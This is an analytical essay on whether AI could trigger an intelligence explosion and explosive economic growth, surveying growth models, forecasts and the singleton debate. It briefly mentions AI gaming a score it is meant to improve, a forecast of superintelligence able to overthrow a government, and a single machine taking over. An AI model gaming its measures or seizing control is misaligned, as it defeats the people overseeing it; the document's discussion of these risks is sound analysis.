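Davidson also argues that people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should become more optimistic about the third stage, because something must have made research more productive. That seems only partly right, because a discovery like reinforcement learning on reasoning can speed up progress for a year or two without making the next discovery easier. If that happened at Anthropic, the speed-up is weak evidence of how progress would respond to a much larger supply of AI researchers.

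Overall, Davidson thinks accelerating progress "still could go either way", which seems about right on the public evidence. Even if it never happens, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and thinks people couldn't handle even that.

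## Whether the whole economy would speed up

AI research could become ten times faster while the production of steel, food and electricity carried on much as before. That would be an intelligence explosion without an economic one, and it would give whoever controlled the AI less power than if the whole economy had sped up. Armies need vehicles and ammunition, data centres need power stations, and all of these depend on factories. A company with brilliant software in an ordinary economy would still have to get most of these things from other people.

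Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop inside an AI company needs only the narrow kind. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency made an AI twice as good at finding further improvements, but 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% more useful for running a hospital, AI research could accelerate for years without much change in the hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, mostly in fields where a computer can check the answers, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But broad capabilities might catch up quickly. An AI that is good only at improving algorithms could discover a way for models to learn new jobs, including hospital work, from very little data.

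*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, divides the economy's tasks into cognitive and physical ones. Even unlimited artificial intelligence could have only a modest direct effect on output if production still needs physical work. But the indirect effect could be enormous if the AI finds ways to make physical work far more productive.

### Machines that build machines

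In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. That is about ten times the average rate since 1900, and output would double in less than three years instead of about 23.

The case for expecting this starts from the fact that companies can build more machines but not more people. At present, extra machines are of limited use without extra workers, so a shortage of labour holds back growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider what happens if machines can do every job. Machines can then build and run more machines, and in the simplest version of the model the economy ends up growing at this rate:

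growth rate = s × A − d

Here s is the share of output that people invest in new machines, A is the value of a machine's yearly output divided by the machine's cost, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year.

If s is 20%, A is 0.4 and d is 5%, growth is only 3% a year. Reaching 30% with the same rate of investment would take machines that produce 1.75 times their cost every year. So full automation isn't enough for explosive growth; the machines also have to be cheap relative to what they produce. Trammell and Korinek expect A to rise, since inventors would gain much more from improving the machines than from helping a comparatively small human workforce. Growth would then keep getting faster.

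Machines could also do research. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, they do all of it, so some of the extra output goes into building more machines, which produce more ideas, which raise output again. Output in the model reaches infinity at a finite date, though Ord's objection to singular growth applies here too, since factories take time to build. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1 and the returns to new ideas are strong enough, machines may need to do only half of the tasks in production and research for growth to explode in this way.

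Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, whereas automating research alone might not. The case for an economy-wide speedup therefore depends more on robots than on automated scientists. This counts against the view that an explosion in software would speed up the rest of the economy.

Land and minerals are finite, and a scarce enough resource would eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek think this is far off. Natural resources receive less than 5% of all income, and humanity uses less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. In one version of their model, landowners receive 5% of income, and automation raises machine owners' share from 33% to 95%. Technological progress that would have supported growth of 1.5% a year then supports 20%.

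### Ten thousand years of growth

Explosive growth looks less strange against a long enough stretch of history. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used population estimates going back to one million BC to argue that more people have more ideas, which allow the land to feed still more people. If so, population should grow faster as it gets larger, and he found that it did for most of history. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the Old World, the largest of them, had the most advanced technology, and Tasmania had some of the simplest.

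Hanson sees a few sudden jumps in the same record. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

But nobody counted people or output for most of this period, so the figures for dates before about 1800 are largely educated guesses. Researchers also calculated some of the early output figures from the population figures, so the two aren't independent evidence. Such data can't really show whether growth sped up smoothly or in jumps. Two jumps are also too few to predict whether or when another will come.

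The last 150 years don't fit the pattern, because growth in the richest countries has been steady. Davidson attributes this to falling birth rates. As people grew richer, they had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people and ideas. The same change is why the 1960 population model that Thorstad cites failed. If AI can do the work of people, extra output could once again produce extra workers. This seems a good reason to take explosive growth seriously, but it depends much more on the theory than on the ancient data.

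### Weak links

Many economists who doubt that growth will explode accept that AI will keep improving quickly. Their doubts concern weak links, which are essential tasks that are hard to speed up. Suppose half of all workers make goods, the other half look after people, and everyone wants goods and care in fixed proportions. If machines come to make all the goods, the workers who made them can move into care. The amount of care then doubles, and the machines can double the supply of goods to match, so output doubles. Better machines for making goods can't raise output further, because no workers are left to move into care.

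In practice, people can substitute to some extent. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a formula for the gain when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks:

output after ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − f))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here f is the share of spending that went to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Unlike the example with care workers, the formula assumes that nobody changes jobs. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

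| Tasks that become free | Share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, taken as half of all labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of everything | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, so in their view unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. If σ is 1 or more, output becomes infinite as soon as any task is free. The answer therefore depends heavily on σ, and economists haven't settled its value. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and note that estimates fall on both sides of 1.

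The history of computing supports a low value. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, as Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. When an industry becomes more productive, its prices fall, and people spend a growing share of their money on whatever is still expensive. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Farming produces far more than it used to but is now a tiny part of rich economies, so further improvements in farming hardly affect overall growth.

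Weak links can delay an explosion without preventing it. Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which automation leads to new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite by about 2060. But if people must always do some of the tasks, growth eventually falls to a low rate set by how fast people improve. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether and how soon machines can take over the last human tasks.

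The simulations rest on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". On their main estimates, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Neither simulation includes an intelligence explosion, because both assume that new ideas will affect machines as they have in the past. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links.

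In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the wider debate, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu find that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth if AI can replace people in most or all tasks, but they don't think high confidence in that outcome is justified. One of their reasons is that governments could limit the use of AI through regulation. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition has already had some effect, leading to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such limits would be harder to maintain if a country without them started growing faster than the others.

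### Estimates for the next few years

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu starts with the roughly 20% of work in the American economy that AI could affect, and assumes that using AI will be profitable within ten years for 23% of it, or 4.6% of all work. Average cost savings of about 14% on this work raise productivity by roughly 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of these choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year.

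Even if AI were profitable to use for all the affected work, Acemoglu's method would give a gain of only about 3% over ten years. But the method is based on modest savings on a limited set of tasks, so it is reasonable evidence about the near-term effects of AI systems like those of 2024 and very weak evidence about what would happen if machines could do nearly every job.

William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming explosion in the whole economy. His model, as described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, assumes a constant number of workers, technology that makes capital 10% more productive each year, and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.25 between labour and information capital. Under these assumptions, growth accelerates and capital owners receive a rising share of income. Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and the data contradicted four of them. For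 example, productivity growth should have been rising but was slowing. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

One of these tests is whether capital owners receive a growing share of income, but a stable share doesn't rule out a coming acceleration. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, growth accelerates while that share stays at around 36%. Machines do more and more of the tasks, but the things they produce also get cheaper, and the two effects on the share roughly cancel out.

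Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for the American economy in 2030, without saying how likely each is. In these scenarios, gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for sale, is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without AI. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15% a year, which is half of Davidson's threshold. The scenario assumes no rapid progress in robotics. Faster discovery of new ideas raises labour productivity by less than 1% in every scenario, partly because research still needs physical work. They think this estimate is probably too low, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

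### What would change an economist's mind

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

This is some evidence against explosive growth in the next year or two, but not much evidence about the 2030s. Korinek and colleagues point out that people should expect muted effects on the labour market both if AI's impact will stay small and if a large impact has only just begun. Their three scenarios hardly diverge until after 2027. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on American business, about 75 years pass before anyone could tell from growth rates whether machines will eventually do everything.

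Data on prices and spending could settle more, and sooner. Suppose AI becomes much cheaper at a fixed set of tasks. If those tasks then take up a larger share of all spending, σ is above 1, and economists who rely on the weak-links argument should change their minds. If the share shrinks, as it did for farming, their argument holds up. The set of tasks has to stay fixed because spending on AI also rises whenever AI takes over a new task.

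A second useful measurement would be the time automated factories, together with the mines and power stations that supply them, take to produce a copy of themselves. If that time fell to a year or two, it would be hard to keep doubting explosive growth. Someone who expects explosive growth should reconsider if cheap machines had been able to do nearly every job for five or ten years and growth had still stayed near 3%.

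Even then, slow GDP growth wouldn't rule out someone gaining overwhelming power. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services as work that people may always want humans to do. If most spending went to such services, GDP might grow slowly while the production of drones and chips rose a thousandfold. Weak links also make an economy easier to damage, and Jones warns that they could bring the dangers of AI before the benefits. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it could run a factory.

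## What forecasters expect and how well they have done

Growth models and company data leave a lot to judgment, and several groups have estimated probabilities. For an intelligence explosion within about three years, their estimates range from less than 10% to more than 50%. Some of the spread reflects disagreement, but much of it arises because the groups answered different questions. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research by 2028, for example, may still doubt that progress would then speed up.

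### Forecasts of an explosion

METR (2025) ran one of the few surveys with a precise question about acceleration, a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute published in August 2025. The 18 participants were eight experts in AI research or in forecasting AI progress and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would grow by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. That would require progress to become three times as fast. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

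Participants also said how hypothetical news would change their forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two medians would be 20.5% and 18%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey would think a tripling more likely than not, though some superforecasters would still doubt it.

These answers suggest that in 2025 the experts doubted mainly that AI would be able to replace researchers soon enough. If a tripling has a 20% chance overall, but more than a 50% chance once AI can replace researchers, then AI has at most about a 40% chance of reaching that point in time. The evidence is weak because there were only eight experts.

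Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast in May that covers only that earlier step. *Automating AI Research* gives a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that Clark put the chance at 30% by 2027. Part of the evidence is a test in which Anthropic's models speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

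Clark doesn't think AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but argues that most progress comes from making systems larger and fixing what breaks. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees about the engineering but draws a different conclusion. Lambert expects AI to be superhuman at engineering large training runs within a few years, which would make experiments far easier, but doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature.

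### The AI Futures model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known detailed forecast, describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company and superintelligence follows in 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since built a simulation that it updates every few months.

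Its first milestone is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a simple way to estimate the date, which is to subtract 1 from the factor by which AI speeds up engineers and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current factor of 2, a doubling every five months, and a factor of 20 at the milestone. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in the spring of 2028. If the factor in August was instead 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives nearly four years.

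The full simulation continues to later milestones. It includes the AI's research taste (its judgment about which experiments are worth running) and the effect of faster research on the next models. Since August it has also included the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better algorithms. Ord emphasises this kind of minimum generation time, and including it slowed the simulated explosions.

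According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), changes to the modelling shifted the median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, more than all the new evidence did. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the coding milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest recent change in forecasts came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as AI good enough that a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They calculate from METR's figures that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August simulations had given less than a 4% chance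 of that speedup by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings.

They responded by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by about that much. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI, and there is little public evidence on that. If Anthropic was mostly catching up with other companies on reinforcement learning, the filter keeps the wrong futures. The low probability that the model gave this result is also a reason to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but could not reach a strong conclusion.

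Other people published forecasts in the same weeks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were overreacting. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported the view of Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind.

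| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, with no slowdown | About 33% |
| Kokotajlo | An explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
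| Erdil | The same | About 20% |

The last figure is Patel's summary. Erdil himself gave a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, a feedback loop would run through many orders of magnitude on a fixed supply of chips and data, and said it might deliver ten years of progress in six months. His median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge, and that even the lower one is high enough to justify a serious plan.

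### Forecasts of general progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a much larger panel about general AI progress between 20 April and 11 May. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

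The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional, so the overall chance is lower. Multiplying the two medians gives about 40%. Their conditional 25% chance by 2039 becomes about 20% overall.

The panel was forecasting AGI, not an intelligence explosion. AGI in this sense could arrive after decades of steady progress, or AI research could accelerate enormously while AI remained poor at a few occupations. But a large explosion in the next few years would probably lead to AGI well before 2039, so it is hard to accept the panel's forecast and also think such an explosion likely.

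### Reasons for doubt

A sceptic can argue that established trends rarely break. The philosopher Dan Williams points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. A prediction that the fastest transformation in history will happen within a few years therefore needs unusually strong evidence.

This is a good reason to be cautious about the rest of the economy, but less clearly a reason to expect slow progress in AI, where the established trends are already very steep. In the spring of 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that existing trends would lead to something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three or four years if they merely continued. On that estimate, anyone who doubts this timeline has to predict a break in the trends.

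Milestones also tend to have smaller or later effects than people expect. One participant in METR's survey warned that developers would train their models towards the tests, even unintentionally, so a high score might not carry over to other work. The superforecasters doubted the later steps even more. Their median probability for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, was below 0.5%, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. The gap remained even under the assumption that AI progress would speed up threefold or tenfold. The superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers, and the possibility that people would intervene.

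Another argument against superintelligence arriving soon is that many conditions would all have to hold. Suppose it arrives by 2030 only if AI takes over AI research, scarce compute does not hold that research back, improvements do not run out early, and the gains spread beyond programming and mathematics. If each condition has a 60% chance, the chance of all four is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%.

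The multiplication is valid only if each 60% already assumes that the previous steps have happened. People often judge each step by itself, and these steps probably share causes. Suppose each step has a 95% chance if useful improvements are plentiful and a 25% chance if they are scarce. If the two cases are equally likely, each step still has a 60% chance by itself. But the chance of all four is 81% in the first case and 0.4% in the second, for an average of 41%. Each success makes it more likely that improvements are plentiful, so the chances of the later steps rise to 80%, 90% and 94%.

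Correlation also raises the chance that none of the four happens, from under 3% to about 16%. The argument from long chains is therefore a useful warning against treating a detailed scenario as a forecast, but it can't establish that the probability is low.

People who forecast an explosion are a selected group. Someone who finds the idea absurd is unlikely to spend years modelling it, and METR invited its experts for their background in AI or in forecasting it. Clark also has a stake in a company that benefits if people believe its products will soon build their own successors. But superforecasters were also selected, mostly for accuracy on geopolitical questions, which may be poor preparation for this one. Each group's track record seems a better guide than how its members were selected.

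### The record so far

People who expected fast progress have recently been more accurate. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, six to eighteen months would have been a good estimate. Todd expected more progress than most people did, but still predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

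Other forecasts went wrong in the same direction. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026, and a mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Few experts who gave the 60% estimate can have expected the first solution so soon, though an early success doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

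Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Soon after the survey closed, on 8 May, METR measured Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, close to the level forecast for the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes a similar experience at METR, where a forecaster's predictions for the year looked much too conservative after a month.

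The people who predicted an explosion have a more mixed record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. METR's report then led the group to conclude that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. They had overestimated the pace of progress in general but underestimated AI-driven acceleration, which matters most for an explosion. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

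### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that AI systems would be held back by how poorly they learn on the job. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel instead expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

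The main reason was mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve high-school competition problems. Two years later it solved a Millennium Prize problem, though it still showed little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields. That is a serious weakness for mathematicians, who want to understand their subject. Patel argues that it matters less in AI research, because companies mostly want methods that work, even without much theory behind them. Persistence and a talent for combining known ideas might therefore achieve even more there than in mathematics.

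In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered several critics. One reader who uses AI at work every day reported seeing nothing like this. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but said rapid progress in the narrow field of AI research would lead to better AI in general.

Cindy Wu raised the harder problem that, before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that captures what people want and that the AI can't game. Patel answered that such measures already exist, for example how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods invented for one purpose also often work for others, as the Transformer did after its start in translation. Patel also answered the objection that better AI needs better data, saying that most of the improvement has come from filtering and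 from AI-written text, which AI researchers can handle without expertise in other fields.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. A computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing an idea in AI research may take a large training run. Text prediction is easy to measure, but OpenAI's figures for it improved sharply in 2026 without a matching jump in capability scores. Epoch AI's test required models to invent a training method, which is the kind of well-defined problem that Patel expects AI to be good at. But the two models that didn't already know the answer fell far short of the human method.

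Williams takes a position between the two sides, arguing that the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than enthusiasts expect, and superintelligence more uneven, but neither point shows that the enthusiasts are wrong about where AI is heading. Williams adds that no sceptical argument is decisive, so sceptics should allow for the possibility that the enthusiasts are right, and governments should take it into account. This is sensible policy advice, but it concedes little to the enthusiasts about an intelligence explosion, which is by definition a claim about speed.

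### What past underestimates can show

Forecasters have underestimated AI's benchmark scores, which is good evidence that AI will be able to do AI research sooner than most of them thought. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen after that, because the scores rose while companies kept adding chips, data and staff. Nobody has yet seen progress accelerate without such additions, so forecasters have no track record of predicting it.

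METR's survey can illustrate how much difference this makes. Suppose the experts surveyed had given AI a 40% chance of replacing researchers in time, and a 50% chance of a tripling after that. If two years of surprises persuaded them to double the first number, their overall estimate would rise from 20% to 40%. To raise the second number, they would need evidence that more research labour keeps producing faster progress, which a benchmark score can't provide. METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence of this, but the company's compute was growing throughout.

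The misses also shouldn't be counted as dozens of independent mistakes, because one surprise can make many forecasts wrong at once. Most of Todd's 18 months fell in a period when reinforcement learning and AI agents worked better than almost anyone had expected. Given this record, it would be reasonable to expect automated AI research years earlier, but to change the probability of an explosion afterwards much less.

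## The singleton and the alternatives to it

A forecast of how fast AI will improve leaves open who will be in charge afterwards. One agency could control everything, or several independent powers could remain. People who argue about which would be better often compare a good version of one with a bad version of the other.

### What counts as a singleton

According to Bostrom, a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. An agency that has these abilities but hardly ever uses them still qualifies as a singleton.

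Taken literally, no agency could prevent every threat. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) gives the example of the end of the universe, which would eliminate any agency whatever it did. It seems reasonable to count only threats from other agents, since Bostrom wanted the concept for studying rivalry and coordination. The definition then gives these answers in some difficult cases:

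| Case | Singleton? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A world government with independent space colonies in reach | No | It doesn't control the colonies and can't rule out a challenge from them |
| A dominant country that rivals can still devastate | No | The rivals can refuse its demands |
| A moral code that its followers enforce on everyone | Sometimes | The code must direct what the world does together, as well as forbid things |
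| All advanced cultures adopting the same values | Sometimes | They must also manage to act together |
| An AI that keeps the peace and otherwise stays out of sight | Yes | It could step in anywhere, even if it rarely does |
| A treaty that binds powerful AI systems | Sometimes | It must cover most important matters, and nobody must be able to leave |

Whether a dominant country counts as a singleton depends on what its rivals can do. Terrorists can kill people without threatening a government's supremacy, but a nuclear-armed state can make demands. Assadi gives the example of North Korea in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and its artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

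Bostrom counts shared values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency in a broad sense. That seems too loose, because people who want the same thing can still fail to get it. Allied armies, for example, sometimes shell each other by mistake. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on "singleton" requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent, which is a better test.

Suppose five AI systems, each working for a different country, change their own code so that none of them can break a treaty. The five together form a singleton if the treaty settles who may have weapons, territory and tax revenue, even though there are still five countries, but not if it only bans engineered plagues. Human institutions can be just as hard to classify. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when its first constitution left most power with its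 members.

A singleton could contain parties, companies and religions that compete with each other, much as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could elect the people who run it. The concept is broad, which makes it useful but also easy to misuse. For instance, evidence that the world's cultures are converging would make some kind of singleton more likely without making a world dictator more likely.

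### Whether one will eventually form

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005, Bostrom thought this was more likely than not. He cited the long trend towards larger social units, the need to solve global problems, and the possibility that one agency gains a decisive technological lead.

Political organisation has grown in scale from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Assadi sees something similar in the history of life, from single cells to complex animals to ant colonies and wolf packs. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, so a sceptic can use the same history to predict that none will.

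The last step might also be harder than the earlier ones. Smaller groups have often united against a common enemy, and a world state would have none. Large units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires dissolved. Bostrom accepts that extra layers of bureaucracy would make some singletons much less efficient. AI might reduce this inefficiency, since copies of one loyal system could replace officials with their own interests.

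Global problems give people a reason to want a singleton, but one may not form. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and neither could force a great power to obey. People have also solved some shared problems without a central authority. Assadi describes how the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing in the 1970s. They limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved one spot along each day, and did all the monitoring themselves. On a larger scale, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

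A technological lead is the strongest of Bostrom's reasons to expect a singleton, because a leader that could stop others from catching up could form one without their consent. But several countries might advance at nearly the same time, leaving none with such a lead.

Some technologies also work against a singleton. Bostrom mentions cryptography, which could hide communication and wealth from a central authority. Cryptography would be much less of an obstacle to a singleton based on shared values, and it could even help rivals reach agreements by letting them prove one fact without revealing others.

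Distance is a more lasting obstacle. A government on Earth would wait more than eight years for a reply from the nearest star, and a rebellion on the far side of the galaxy could be tens of thousands of years old before anyone here heard of it. A singleton on that scale would have to give every settlement the same goals or enforcement system before the settlers left, and rely on these not to change, because its orders would arrive too late to govern by. If independent groups settle other stars before a singleton forms, it may never be able to bring them under its control.

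Bostrom's view that a singleton is "more likely than not" to form seems defensible, given his broad definition and the lack of a time limit. But it implies little about whether one will form this century, and the historical trend supports it less than he suggests.

### A balance of power

The most familiar alternative is a world of several states or blocs, none of which can conquer the rest. Its stability depends largely on whether attack or defence is easier. Assadi suggests that a coalition with nuclear weapons and only 5% of the world's output could have significant leverage over one with 95%. A country that found a way to block nuclear missiles might be able to conquer the others without having become any richer.

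War is destructive, so rational rivals should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60–40 and avoid the deaths. But the larger share would make the favoured country even stronger, and nothing would stop it from making new demands later. The two sides may also disagree about the odds, because revealing a strength to prove it can weaken it. The United States, for example, can't easily show that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without helping an enemy to plan one.

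AI could make a balance of power easier to maintain if it made promises easier to verify, or harder if it made deception easier. Rapid progress would also make it harder, because each new weapon changes each side's odds of winning a conflict. A balance of power therefore looks reasonably stable when technology changes slowly and the weak can always retaliate, but fragile during an intelligence explosion.

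Space might eventually favour defence, since the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other in tens of billions of years. Scholars disagree about what happens before then. Phil Torres argues in Nautilus, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, that spreading through the universe could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a published reply, argues that this picture of a war of all against all is largely flawed, and warns that taking it too seriously could delay human flourishing in space.

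### Many specialised AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could surpass people at everything without any single system having goals for the world. One service might design chips, another might test the designs and a third might look for security flaws. Each would do a bounded task with limited resources and then stop. Such services could also do AI research itself, so progress could still be very rapid. People could also have independently built systems check one another's work.

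This is mainly a view about how companies will build AI. If they build it as services, a takeover by a single machine is less likely, but a government that owned all the best services could still use them to dominate everyone else. Services therefore lead to a multipolar world only if several powers have access to good ones.

The arrangement may also be hard to maintain, because a company that lets one AI agent plan and carry out a whole project saves the time its staff would spend connecting the services. AI systems already complete long software tasks by themselves, and customers evidently want that. Drexler could answer that a long task still has an end, and that an agent can work for days without developing goals of its own. That is true, but if keeping tasks bounded cost much, companies that didn't do it would win business from those that did.

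### An economy of emulated minds

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future in which people can scan a human brain and run it as software. These emulated minds, or ems, would think and feel much as people do. Employers could copy the best workers as often as they liked, so most ems would be copies of a small number of very productive people.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explains why such minds would probably end up poor. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Software can copy itself almost instantly, so the number of ems could grow much faster than a human population. Suppose the em economy grows very fast, doubling every four weeks, but the number of ems doubles every week. After four weeks, output has doubled, but there are sixteen times as many ems, so average income is an eighth of what it was. Income keeps falling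 until ems earn barely enough to pay for the computers they run on.

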